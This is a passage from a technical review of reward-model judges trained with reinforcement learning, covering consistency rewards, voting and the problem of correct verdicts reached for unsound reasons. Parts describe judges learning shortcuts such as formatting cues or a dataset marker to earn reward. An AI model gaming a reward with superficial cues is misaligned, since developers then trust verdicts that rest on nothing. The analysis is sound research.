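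|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 54.7% / 54.1% | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% |
| One random order per pair | 58.3% / 57.6% | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% |
| Both orders | 59.2% / 58.4% | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% |
| Both orders, reward for being right in both | 58.4% / 58.2% | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% |

The stricter reward made the judge more consistent across response orders but not more accurate when judging in a single order. On PPE Correctness, the share of pairs with a changed verdict fell by 8.1 points. The share it got right in both orders rose by 4.8 points, and the remainder, mostly pairs it got wrong both times, rose from 24.1% to 27.4%. A developer who runs the judge in both orders can discard verdicts that change, but verdicts that are wrong both times look reliable. On JudgeBench, the gain of 3.4 points is about 12 of 350 pairs, so it could be chance. J1's main published results come from the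 version without this reward.

*ConsistRM* (2026) uses the consistency of a judge's own outputs to train it, and reports consistency gains of 1.4 to 5.3 points across several base models.

### When a consistency bonus cancels

Raychev and colleagues gave their story judges a bonus instead. A correct verdict earned 1, plus another 1 if the majority of the sampled verdicts was correct in both response orders. They later realised that this bonus had almost no effect on training.

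Write $a_i$ for the correctness reward of judgment $i$, which is 1 or 0. The majorities are the same for every judgment in a group, so either all the correct ones get the bonus or none do. The reward is therefore $r_i = c\,a_i$, where $c$ is 2 if the group earns the bonus and 1 if it doesn't. If the correctness rewards have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the new rewards have mean $cm$ and standard deviation $cs$:

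$$\frac{r_i - cm}{cs} = \frac{c\,a_i - cm}{cs} = \frac{a_i - m}{s}$$

In the autumn leaves example, six of the eight judgments are correct. The bonus raises the reward for each correct judgment from 1 to 2, the mean from 0.75 to 1.5, and the standard deviation from 0.433 to 0.866. The advantages are still +0.58 for correct judgments and −1.73 for incorrect ones, apart from a negligible difference due to the tiny constant in the denominator. Accordingly, Raychev and colleagues don't attribute any of their judges' gains to the bonus.

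More generally, a bonus has no effect if all correct judgments in a group get the same reward and all wrong judgments get the same lower reward. To change the advantages, it has to give different rewards to judgments that have the same correctness reward, for example by rewarding some correct judgments in a group more than others. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also let the bonus affect the advantages, but the bonus would then double the updates on pairs that the judge already handles consistently.

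Whether J1's stricter reward meets this condition depends on how Whitehouse and colleagues match the judgments from the two orders, which they don't explain. They sample five judgments per order and process both orders in the same batch. If one majority decides for the whole group, the correct judgments either all get 1, which leaves the advantages the same as before, or all get 0, which drops the group out of training.

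If each judgment is instead paired with one from the other order, some correct judgments get 1 and others get 0, so the reward doesn't cancel. This would also counteract position bias. For the judge that picks the first answer 90% of the time, most correct judgments made when A comes first are paired with a wrong one and get 0, so in a large group the average push toward the correct verdict falls from $0.3G$ to about $0.03G$. When B comes first, the few correct judgments are usually paired with a correct one, and the push stays at about $0.28G$. Overall, this makes the judge pick the second answer more often. The drop in changed verdicts on PPE Correctness would fit this version, but it comes from a single training run.

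### Strength of preference

A judge can also learn to predict how much better one answer is than the other. Hong and colleagues trained a version of Think-RM that gives one of six verdicts, on the same scale from −3 to +3 as the labels in HelpSteer3. A verdict earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label exactly, 0.5 if it favors the same answer as the label but by a different amount, and 0 if it favors the other answer.

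The graded reward gives GRPO a training signal in more cases. If all eight judgments pick the right answer but differ on how much better it is, the correctness reward gives GRPO no training signal, while the graded reward still favors the exact matches. But a judgment that earns half credit isn't always reinforced. Suppose three judgments match the label exactly, three have only the right direction, and two have the wrong direction. The mean reward is 0.56, and the advantages are +1.12, −0.16 and −1.44, so the update makes the three half-credit judgments slightly less likely.

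The reward also does not measure how far a verdict is from the label. If the label is −3, verdicts of −2 and −1 both earn 0.5. If the label is −1, a verdict of +1 earns 0, although both scores describe the answers as nearly equal.

The six-level judge scored 84.5% on RewardBench, compared with 86.4% for the one that picks A or B. Hong and colleagues warn against comparing these scores, because the six-level judge had about 4,000 training pairs and the other had about 6,000. The finer scale left fewer pairs because they dropped those that QwQ-32B never got right, and matching the exact strength of a preference is harder than matching which response is preferred.

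### Equally good answers

Two answers can be about equally good. Suppose the pair about autumn leaves had a different answer B: "In autumn, green chlorophyll fades, so the leaf's yellow pigments show through." Both answers would then be correct and within the limit. If the dataset allows only A or B as the label, someone has to pick one, and the choice may be nearly random.

If annotators choose at random between two equally good answers, their labels only add noise to training. If they tend to choose the longer one, the judge learns to prefer longer answers too, and these pairs have no difference in quality to counteract that preference.

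*Each Prompt Matters* (2025), by the Shopee LLM Team, follows the RM-R1 recipe but lets the judge answer A, B or TIE, and adds 6,000 pairs labeled as ties. The reward is still 1 for matching the label and 0 otherwise, so calling a tie when A is better earns the same 0 as choosing B. The judge has 8 billion parameters, and its verdicts helped train CompassMax-V3-Thinking, a much larger model for online shopping and general tasks.

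Where a reference answer exists, the judge compares the policy's answer with it. The policy earns 1 if its answer is better or equally good and 0 if it is worse. If the judge could not declare a tie, an answer as good as the reference would get 1 or 0 more or less arbitrarily.

On the company's own test set, the judge recognised 98.8% of ties, compared with 51.2% for a scalar model. The judge's overall accuracy of 83.8% suggests that it didn't reach the 98.8% by calling ties too often. The comparison also puts the scalar model at a disadvantage, because it rarely gives two answers the same score and so needs a threshold to call a tie.

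### Scores from pairwise labels

The order of two answers can't affect a judge that reads one answer at a time. Training a policy with such a judge also takes less compute, since the judge doesn't have to compare every pair. But it has to give a score, and preference labels don't include scores to train it on.

Whitehouse and colleagues trained such a judge from preference pairs alone. They split each pair into two inputs, each containing the request and one answer. For each input, the judge writes a rationale and a score from 0 to 10, with up to one decimal place. The judge receives a reward of 1 if it gives the preferred answer the higher score.

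This reward depends only on the order of the scores. Giving the short answer about leaves 8.0 and the long one 3.0 earns a reward of 1, and so does giving them 5.1 and 5.0. Scores that satisfy every label still do so after any change that keeps their order, such as squeezing them all into the range from 6 to 7. The Bradley–Terry loss constrains the scores more because it depends on the size of the difference between them. The labels also compare only answers to the same prompt, so a judge could use a different scale for each prompt without losing reward, and a 7 for a story might not mean the same thing as a 7 for a proof.

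Whitehouse and colleagues trained two versions of J1 with the same labels and base model. The first scores a single answer at a time, and the second reads both answers together and scores each. The second version's scores clustered around a few values, with larger gaps between preferred and rejected answers than the first's.

The 8-billion-parameter single-answer judge reached a position-consistent accuracy of 53.8% on PPE Correctness, compared with 43.9% for the best pairwise version. Part of this lead comes from the measure, because a pairwise judge has to be right in both response orders, while a single-answer judge has to be right only once. The single-answer judge gave both responses the same score in 9.4% of the pairs. If each of these ties counts as half a correct verdict, its accuracy is 58.5%, about the same as the pairwise judge's in a single order.

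A judge that scores answers separately can still be subject to some effects of order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that when judges score answers with a rubric, a cosmetic reordering of the rubric's parts can change which answer scores highest. With GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in the study by one measure, this happened in 21% to 38% of cases.

### Training on known scores

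If the dataset contains a score for each answer, the reward can fix the scale as well. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had gpt-oss-120b score answers from 0 to 9 and treated its scores as the truth. For a true score $s$ and a judge's score $s'$, the reward is

$$r = \frac{M - (s' - s)^2}{M}$$

where $M$ is the largest possible squared error, in this case $9^2 = 81$. Output without a valid score earns −1. If the true score is 7, a judge earns 1 for a 7, 0.99 for a 6, 0.89 for a 4 and 0.40 for a 0. Giving two answers 5.1 and 5.0, or squeezing every score into a narrow range, no longer earns full reward.

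Squared error favors cautious scores. If a judge assigns a 50% probability to a true score of 3 and 50% to a 9, it minimizes its expected error by answering 6, even though it assigns no probability to 6 being correct.

GRPO standardises the rewards, so even the difference between 1 and 0.99 can matter. If six judgments give the true score and two miss it by one, the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73. But if four judgments are exact, three miss by one and one is invalid, the advantages are +0.39, +0.37 and −2.65, so the update does little except discourage the invalid output. Liu, Yu and colleagues report that 5% to 10% of outputs were badly formatted before reinforcement learning. At those rates, between 34% and 57% of groups of eight contain at least one badly formatted output. This fits their finding that reinforcement learning mainly improved the format, after the judge had already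 learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and scores.

Known scores are harder to collect than preferences. The judge also inherits the scale of whoever supplied them, in this case a model.

### Voting over several judgments

Majority voting makes most of these judges only slightly more accurate. Voting over 32 samples raised the 8-billion-parameter J1's accuracy on PPE from 59.8% to 61.3%, and the 70-billion-parameter version's from 69.6% to 70.4%. Hong and colleagues tested voting on judges that imitate QwQ-32B's written explanations, and using 16 judgments instead of one raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 72.0% to 72.2%. Raychev and colleagues also got modest gains from voting.

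Single-answer judges gain more because averaging their scores breaks ties. Whitehouse and colleagues raised the 70-billion-parameter single-answer J1 from 57.8% to 70.0% on PPE by averaging 32 scores per answer.

DeepSeek-GRM also adds up the scores from its sampled judgments. With 32 samples and a second model to filter them, its accuracy on PPE rose from 62.2% to 65.2%. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained the second model, a scalar model, to predict whether a judgment is correct, and only the scores from the 16 judgments it rates highest are added up. Adding up all 32 scores without this filter raised accuracy by only 0.6 points on each half of PPE, so most of the gain came from the filter.

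These gains from voting depend on how the single judgment is generated. Most of the comparisons use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step and tends to be more accurate than a random sample. Averaged over four test sets, DeepSeek-GRM scored 67.9% with one random sample, 69.9% with greedy decoding and 71.0% with voting over 32 samples. Voting therefore improved on a random sample by 3.1 points but on greedy decoding by only 1.1.

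Voting removes only errors that vary between samples. If a judge has a 70% chance of being right on every pair, a majority of 31 judgments is right about 99% of the time. But if it is always right on 70% of the pairs and always wrong on the rest, voting leaves its accuracy at 70%. On a pair where each judgment has a 40% chance of being right, voting over 31 judgments lowers that chance to about 13%. J1's small gains from voting suggest that most of its errors are consistent across samples.

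Position bias is a consistent error if every sample shows the answers in the same order, so Liu, Wang and colleagues shuffle the answers before each sample. A judge that is right 90% of the time in one order and 30% in the other averages 60% over an equal mix of orders, so the majority is usually right. Shuffling can't correct a preference for long answers, because that preference doesn't depend on position. The second model may not correct it either, because it learned which judgments are correct from the same kind of preference labels, which may also favor long answers.

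## Correct verdicts reached for the wrong reasons

Judges are sometimes rewarded for correct verdicts that rest on false or irrelevant reasons. The harm depends on how often this happens and whether training makes it rarer. Three groups published measurements in January and February 2026. On HelpSteer3 alone, their estimates of how many correct verdicts had unsound rationales range from 6% to 59%, depending on the judge and how the researchers checked.

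### Luck with two possible verdicts

*Judging the Justification* shows that two judges that reach the correct verdict equally often earn the same average reward, whatever their reasons. The same kind of reward is more informative about reasoning in maths. On a maths problem with an open answer, an unsound rationale has a close to zero chance of reaching the correct answer, because a faulty method can end in almost any number. A judge has only two verdicts to choose from, so even a coin toss is correct half the time. An unsound rationale can do better than a coin toss if it relies on something that tends to accompany the better answer, such as tidy formatting.

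Suppose 40% of a judge's rationales are sound, and the judge reaches the correct verdict with probability $p = 0.95$ when its rationale is sound and $q = 0.6$ when it is unsound. Out of 100 judgments, on average, 38 of the 40 with sound rationales and 36 of the 60 with unsound rationales reach the correct verdict. So 36 of the 74 correct verdicts, or about 49%, have an unsound rationale.

This also weakens the training signal. In a large group of such judgments, the mean reward is 0.74 and the standard deviation is 0.44. A sound rationale earns 0.95 on average, so its average advantage in GRPO is (0.95 − 0.74)/0.44 = +0.48. The table compares this with an open-answer problem on which only 2% of unsound attempts succeed:

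| | Two verdicts ($q = 0.6$) | Open answer ($q = 0.02$) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct outputs | 74% | 39% |
| Share of correct outputs that are unsound | 49% | 3% |
| Average advantage of a sound rationale | +0.48 | +1.14 |
| Average advantage of an unsound rationale | −0.32 | −0.76 |

These are averages over many judgments. A single lucky judgment gets an advantage of +0.59, the same as a sound judgment with the correct verdict.

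Wang, Wang and colleagues, who made the two-option argument, also compared the two kinds of task directly. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check several models' solutions to problems from MATH against reference solutions. Correct answers with invalid working were very rare. Developers who train models on maths often drop multiple-choice and true/false questions, or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. That isn't possible for a judge whose task is to choose between two answers. Asking the judge for scores doesn't help if the reward depends only on which score is higher.

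### Why correctness rewards might still improve reasoning

Lucky judgments don't by themselves show that training goes wrong. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding correct answers favors sound reasoning whenever $p$ exceeds $q$. Let $g$ be the share of outputs with sound reasoning. The mean reward is $\mu = gp + (1-g)q$, the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, and in a large group the average advantages are

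$$\bar{A}_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-g)(p-q)}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar{A}_{\text{unsound}} = -\frac{g\,(p-q)}{\sigma}$$

If $p$ is larger than $q$, the average advantage is positive for sound reasoning and negative for unsound reasoning, however small $g$ is. Training should therefore make sound reasoning more common. If 40% of a model's outputs are sound, their average advantage is +1.22 in the best case, where sound reasoning always reaches the correct verdict and unsound reasoning never does. By this argument, sound reasoning should also become more common in the judge whose sound outputs average +0.48, but more slowly. Wen and colleagues also expect the gap to widen during training, as $p$ rises and $q$ falls.

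Wen and colleagues' evidence comes from maths. A common test gives a model $K$ attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt gets the right answer. On this test, untrained models often catch up with trained ones when $K$ is large, which led some researchers to conclude that training adds no new ability. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also right, using an 8-billion-parameter model to check the reasoning. The trained 32-billion-parameter model then stayed ahead of its untrained base for every $K$ up to 1,024. Lucky answers could still be rare in maths, because even a small chance of success adds up over many attempts. An unsound method that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of getting at least one right answer in 100 attempts.

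The argument fails if a shortcut produces correct verdicts more often than sound reasoning does. The marker that identified many of the rejected answers in Skywork Reward Preference offered such a shortcut. If the shortcut is always correct ($q = 1$), sound reasoning is correct 95% of the time ($p = 0.95$), and 40% of rationales are sound, the average advantage of a sound rationale is −0.21, so training makes sound rationales less common.

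A shortcut can also displace sound rationales when $p$ exceeds $q$ on average. Suppose 40% of the rationales are sound, 50% are near-guesses that are right 52% of the time, and 10% use a shortcut that is always right. The average $q$ is still 0.6, but the shortcut has an average advantage of +0.59, compared with +0.48 for sound rationales and −0.50 for guesses. The shortcut and sound rationales both replace guesses, but the shortcut grows faster. Once guesses are rare, the mean reward exceeds 0.95, and the average advantage of sound rationales turns negative.

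Training a judge may also fail to lower $q$. A model can learn to predict labels without writing reasons, as the no-rationale judge did in Mahan and colleagues' experiment. A judge that writes rationales could still predict labels this way, and its rationales would then have little to do with its verdicts. If this raises $q$ to 0.9, the average advantage of a sound rationale shrinks from +0.48 to +0.11. Researchers therefore have to measure whether correctness rewards improve a judge's reasons.

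### Flawed critiques behind correct verdicts

Wang, Wang and colleagues compared judges' critiques with the annotators' written reasons in the HelpSteer3 validation set. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract the main arguments from each and measure how much the two lists overlapped.

The overlap is an F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's arguments that the annotators also made with the share of the annotators' arguments that the judge also made. If the annotators' only argument for answer A about autumn leaves is the word limit, and the judge cites the limit and the friendly tone, the two shares are 1/2 and 1, and the F1 score is 0.67. A judge that cites only the tone scores 0. When the researchers use this score in training, they count a critique as sound if it scores above 0.5.

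On this measure, critiques were flawed in 44.2% of the correct verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1, 33.6% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.1% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one example, about the causes of the French Revolution, the judge found both answers factually correct and preferred A for its structure. The human critique also favored A, but because B contained historical errors, such as blaming the revolution mainly on the weakness of Louis XVI. The judge missed these errors but still earned the reward because its verdict was correct.

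Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques, so $q$ can be estimated. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the labelled answer in 82% of the HelpSteer3 pairs. If every wrong verdict came with a flawed critique, about 39% of all its critiques were flawed, and 54% of the flawed ones still ended in the correct verdict. The same calculation gives 58% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from coin tosses, which is consistent with the two-option argument.

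The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a grader on 49 critiques that they had labelled as right or wrong. It agreed with their labels on 45, or 92% (95% confidence interval roughly 81% to 97%). If it misgrades right and wrong critiques at the same rate, the 26.1% measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself would correspond to a true rate of about 21%, and the 44.2% for RM-R1 to about 43%. Grading errors alone are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

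The same 49 cases show how much the grader depends on human reasons. Without them, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell to 73%, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 86% to 49%. GPT-4o-mini was right only 27% of the time, far worse than guessing. It would score this low if it accepted nearly every critique and most of the critiques in the sample were flawed. Smaller models may accept a critique because it is fluent.

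### Spurious correctness

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) named this problem spurious correctness, meaning a correct verdict with an unsound rationale. In the paper's example, two answers reply to a message from someone who froze during a presentation. Answer A is sympathetic and has a bulleted list, while answer B is clinical. The judge correctly picks A, but it does so because bullets are easy to scan, whereas the reference rationale is based on A's empathy.

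The spurious correctness rate is the share of correct verdicts whose rationale fails a check against a reference rationale. A second measure, the F-Score (F for fidelity, and unrelated to F1), is the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the rationale are right. The two are linked by

$$\text{F-Score} = \text{static accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness rate})$$

The 32-billion-parameter Reward Reasoning Model, for example, had an accuracy of 74.7% on HelpSteer3, but 59.0% of its correct verdicts had a rationale that failed the check (its spurious correctness rate). Its F-Score is therefore 0.747 × 0.41 = 30.6%.

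Gemini 3 Pro checked the judge's rationale by extracting the decisive factors from the reference rationale, looking for them in the judge's, and returning a pass or a fail. A vague remark that one answer was more detailed failed if the reference named a specific error. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference rationales. For HelpSteer3, it merged the reviews of three annotators into one. RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference have labels but no written reviews, so Gemini 3 Pro used the label to explain why the preferred answer was better.

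The table gives results on HelpSteer3 for some of the judges:

| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | F-Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| RM-R1, 32B, distilled version | 73.2% | 50.7% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 47.4% |
| RM-R1, 32B, with imitation stage | 75.1% | 32.9% | 50.4% |
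| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 15.7% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5, with thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |

The accuracies are within about five points of one another, while the F-Scores range from 31% to 74%. The Reward Reasoning Model and the prompted Qwen3-14B have almost the same accuracy, but their spurious correctness differs by 19 points on HelpSteer3, 17 on RewardBench 2 and 26 on PPE Preference. Lai and colleagues link this gap to how well the judges train policies.

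The study doesn't establish that training with the correctness reward caused the Reward Reasoning Model's 59.0% rate. The two judges with the highest rates both started from a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the study reports no rate for that model before it became a judge. The other version of RM-R1, which imitated stronger models' judgments before GRPO, has a much lower rate, 32.9%. Imitation added little accuracy, but it may have improved the rationales more. The two versions of RM-R1 also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

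Lai and colleagues conclude that models which reason at length before answering are less likely to reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. GPT-5's rate is 11.7% with thinking and 20.5% without, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen3 model also have lower rates with thinking. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a higher rate with thinking on all three datasets, including HelpSteer3, where it is 29.5% with thinking and 24.9% without.

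### Rationale consistency

Spurious correctness is a yes-or-no measure, whereas Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, score how much of the human reasoning a judge recovers. They took 1,000 response pairs from HelpSteer3, 250 each from general conversation, code, science and multilingual tasks, and used GPT-5 to split the annotators' reasons into separate points. The average pair has 4.4 points, and they kept only pairs with three to seven.

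The judge lists five reasons and gives a verdict. Another model then matches the human points to the judge's reasons and scores each match from 0 (missing, contradicted or too vague) to 1 (fully covered). Each reason can match only one point, which stops a judge from covering several points with one broad remark. If pair $k$ has $n_k$ human points and its match scores add up to $S_k$, rationale consistency over $N$ pairs is

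$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

Their main example is a request for powerful ads for something called Tips, with the message that people should play their game in advance to relieve stress and a "count limit 100". Answer A gives four ads full of hashtags. Answer B gives three ads with emphatic slogans under a heading that promises fewer than 100 characters. The annotators preferred B and gave four reasons:

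- A never mentions the name Tips.
- A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads.
- A's ads exceed 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance, which counts against it.

OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 both chose B, so both would receive a correctness reward of 1. The reasons o3-mini gave were that B's heading addresses the character limit, that emoji make B attractive, and that B labels its options clearly. It accepted the heading's claim without counting characters, and its reasons matched none of the four human points. The larger model, o3, reported that at least two of A's ads run to 110 or 120 characters, mentioned the missing name, and acknowledged that B omits the advance play. Its reasons matched three of the four points.

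Across 19 models, the strongest reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. Some models with similar accuracy differed widely in consistency, and o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3. Wang, Liu and colleagues call a model in o3-mini's position "deceptively aligned", which is confusing because in AI safety the term usually means that a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. In this study it means only that the model gives the right label for the wrong reasons. The experiments did not test for hidden goals or an intention to deceive.

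### What correctness-only training does to rationales

Measuring judges only after training can't separate the effect of training from the qualities of the starting model. Two of the studies also measured a judge before and after training with correctness as the only reward.

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 judges with GRPO on HelpSteer3 for two passes over the data, with eight judgments per pair. Rationale consistency, the match between a judge's reasons and human reasons, fell from 0.251 to 0.211 on HelpSteer3. It also fell from 0.239 to 0.168 on 207 creative-writing pairs, which a different group of annotators had reviewed. During training, the correctness reward rose as it did for a comparison judge that was also rewarded for its reasons, but rationale consistency steadily declined.

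The researchers then sorted the individual reasons by type. Before training, 93.6% cited concrete evidence, such as the location of an error. After training, only 45.4% did. Another 32.7% named a criterion without saying where the problem was, for example that the code contains a logical error, compared with 4.8% before. The remaining 21.8% were generic remarks or comments on style. A separate count of flaws shows the same change:

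| Flaw in a stated reason | Before training | After correctness-only training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Praises one answer without comparing it with the other | 17.8% | 62.0% |
| Concerns only style, such as format or length | 3.8% | 26.2% |
| Nobody could verify or refute it from the answers | 2.3% | 21.2% |

A vocabulary comparison by Wang, Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Their correctness-only judge used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques of the HelpSteer3 validation pairs, while a judge also rewarded for its critiques used 4,436. The correctness-only judge used words like "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful" more often, while the other judge used "incorrect" and "unusable" more. But without a count for the untrained model, it is unclear whether the correctness-only judge lost vocabulary or the other judge gained it.

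Lai and colleagues trained two Qwen3 judges with PPO on a mix of chat, code and maths pairs that included HelpSteer3. Each cell gives the figure before and after training on the correctness reward alone:

| Judge and test set | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | F-Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 74.1% → 75.5% | 40.0% → 46.9% | 44.5% → 40.1% |
| 14B, RewardBench 2 | 87.9% → 88.1% | 20.1% → 29.0% | 70.2% → 62.5% |
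| 14B, PPE Preference | 65.2% → 65.7% | 36.9% → 45.7% | 41.1% → 35.6% |
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9% → 72.9% | 45.8% → 44.6% | 39.5% → 40.4% |
| 8B, RewardBench 2 | 82.7% → 89.2% | 24.6% → 25.9% | 62.4% → 66.1% |
| 8B, PPE Preference | 62.2% → 63.7% | 45.2% → 47.4% | 34.1% → 33.5% |

The 14-billion-parameter judge's spurious correctness rose by 7 to 9 points on all three datasets, while its accuracy barely rose. The 8-billion-parameter judge's spurious correctness hardly changed. On RewardBench 2, the smaller judge gained 6.5 points of accuracy and gave a correct verdict with a matching rationale on more pairs than before. Lai and colleagues write that these results confirm that correctness rewards encourage superficial shortcuts, but only one of their two judges clearly got worse, and each result comes from a single training run.

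The smaller judge's result on RewardBench 2 is what Wen and colleagues would predict, but the larger judge's results are not. If sound rationales had a positive average advantage, they should have become more common, yet the larger judge's F-Score fell everywhere. One explanation is that the judge found a shortcut that earned more reward than careful checking. Another is that it became good at predicting the label whatever it wrote, so nothing in the reward kept the rationale informative. Wang, Liu and colleagues favor a version of the first explanation, in which the judge drops evidence checking for easier cues because checking takes more work and is only weakly related to the reward. They did not identify any specific cue the judge used.

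### References written by a model

All these rates depend on the references and on the model that compares them with the judge's reasons. The three measures differ in both respects:

| | Wang, Wang and colleagues | Lai and colleagues | Wang, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Annotators' reasons | Gemini 3 Pro's text, based on annotators' reviews or on the label alone | Annotators' reasons, split up by GPT-5 |
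| Grader | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 Plus or DeepSeek-R1 |
| Result | Overlap of main arguments | Pass or fail on decisive factors | Share of human points recovered |
| Extra false reason | Lowers the overlap | Can cause a fail | No direct penalty |

The share of correct verdicts with flawed reasons depends heavily on how a study measures it, so it makes little sense to compare rates across studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed reasons for 26.1% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 in the first study and 12.4% in the second, although both studies started from the same annotators' comments.

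The references in *R-Align* are weakest where the dataset has no written reasons. There, Gemini 3 Pro is instructed to conclude that the labelled answer wins. If it finds no important difference, it should explain how minor factors such as tone or formatting justify the label. When the label comes from a careless or nearly random vote, the reference is therefore an invented justification, and a judge can fail for giving an honest reason that doesn't match it.

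Gemini 3 Pro also had the lowest spurious correctness rate of any judge in the study, but it had written the references and carried out the check itself. Its results on PPE Preference show why this is a problem. It agreed with only 62.7% of the visitors' votes, yet just 1.6% of its correct verdicts counted as spurious. If many of its errors had been unlucky guesses, its correct verdicts should have included about as many lucky ones. It may instead have had firm reasons that the visitors didn't share. Even so, on pairs where the vote was close to random, it would match about half the labels by chance, and its reasons for those verdicts would resemble the references it had written to justify the same labels. The 1.6% therefore mainly shows that Gemini 3 Pro explains the same verdict in the same way twice, and is poor evidence that the visitors chose for those reasons.

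Favoritism within the Gemini family can't explain the whole table, because GPT-5 with thinking and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking had rates of 11.7% and 12.5% on HelpSteer3, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lai and colleagues use this agreement to answer another objection, that a pair can have several valid rationales. They argue that the reference's reasons must be fairly objective, since strong models tend to give the same ones. Agreement between models from different developers does support this argument. But strong models learn from much of the same text and may tend to pick out the same features, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

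The researchers checked the grader, Gemini 3 Pro, against people on 53 HelpSteer3 cases in which the prompted Qwen3-14B had reached the correct verdict. The grader's F1 score against the human decisions was 0.90. The human graders compared each rationale with the same reference, which Gemini 3 Pro had written, so the check tests the comparison but not the reference itself. It also did not cover the two datasets whose references come from the label alone.

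Wang, Liu and colleagues tested their grader by replacing it with another model. Scores from Qwen3 Plus and DeepSeek-R1 agreed almost perfectly across the models being graded ($R^2$ = 0.98). The ranking of models on HelpSteer3 also resembled the ranking on creative writing, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Both results suggest that the measure is stable. However, both graders used the same lists of human reasons, so they would agree even if the lists left out many valid ones.

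### Valid reasons that nobody listed

When a judge's reasons are scored against an annotator's list, a low score can mean that the reasons were bad or only that they were different. For example, an annotator who prefers answer A about autumn leaves may write only that B breaks the word limit. If the judge writes that B's two semicolons and three technical terms make it hard to follow, its criticism is reasonable but scores zero because it matches nothing on the annotator's list.

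*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* includes an example in which a user wants a list of fighting moves for a game character named Valencia Inferno. The weaker answer misspells "movelist" as "novelists" and the character's name as "Valcia". The annotators listed three other flaws: the wrong name for the game's setting, inconsistent bullets, and a missing section on unique abilities. The correctness-only judge cited both misspellings, which are real, specific errors, and noted that the better answer contained all the required sections, including unique abilities. Its rationale consistency was 0. The untrained judge cited the same misspellings but said that the weaker answer left out the unique abilities section, and scored 0.33. The two judges made nearly the same observation about that section, but only the untrained judge stated it as a flaw in the weaker answer.

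The lists favor criticism because GPT-5 was instructed to keep only problems and errors when splitting up the HelpSteer3 reasons, leaving out annotators' praise. After correctness-only training, far more of the judge's reasons were praise. Part of the fall in rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 may therefore reflect a change from naming one answer's faults to naming the other's strengths. This can't account for the fall in the share of reasons that cite evidence, from 93.6% to 45.4%, because praise can cite evidence too.

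Some of the human reasons also depend on a debatable reading of the request. In the advertising example, three of A's four ads exceed 100 characters, but only because of their hashtags. If the user meant 100 words in total, A's 65 words are well within the limit, and one of the four human reasons is wrong.

The grader can also be too lenient. In one example, a user asks how to stop a Python conversion tool from adding certain imports, and the annotators object that answer A recommends an option that doesn't exist. The judge wrote that the option exists but does something else. The grader counted this as a match with the annotators' reason and the judge earned a reward, although the two statements contradict each other.

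A human baseline would make the scores easier to interpret. Several annotators reviewed each HelpSteer3 pair, so one could score each annotator's reasons against a list drawn from the others' reasons. A judge's score of 0.4 would be close to human performance if annotators recovered half of one another's points, but a serious failing if they recovered 90%.

Comparisons of the same judge before and after training are more reliable than the absolute rates, because the references and the grader stay the same. A judge that gives valid reasons missing from the references loses points in both measurements.

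### Stated reasons and actual causes

All three measures compare one text with another. *Judging the Justification* argues that this is not enough to establish soundness, since a rationale can differ from the reference and still be valid, or resemble it and rest on unsupported claims. A sound rationale can also have no influence on the verdict. For example, a judge could choose A because it is shorter and then write, correctly, that B has too many words. A judge may also weigh the right things and then describe them badly.

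In the setup of *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a judge could stop citing evidence in its list of reasons without becoming more careless about the verdict. The judges could write up to 12,000 tokens, and the decoding settings were chosen to leave room for a thinking process, but the graded text is a short list of reasons. If the judge works through the pair in its thinking and then writes the list, the reward encourages careful thinking but not an informative list. A developer who reads the list to find out why an answer won loses the same information whether or not the thinking also got worse. The difference matters a great deal to a developer who uses only the verdict to train a policy.

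Finding out what a verdict depends on requires changing the input and judging again. In the autumn leaves pair, a developer could shorten B to fourteen words while keeping its account of carotenoids. A judge that chose A only because B was too long should now often choose B. If it still picks A every time but gives a new reason, the word limit probably did not decide the first verdict.

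## Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

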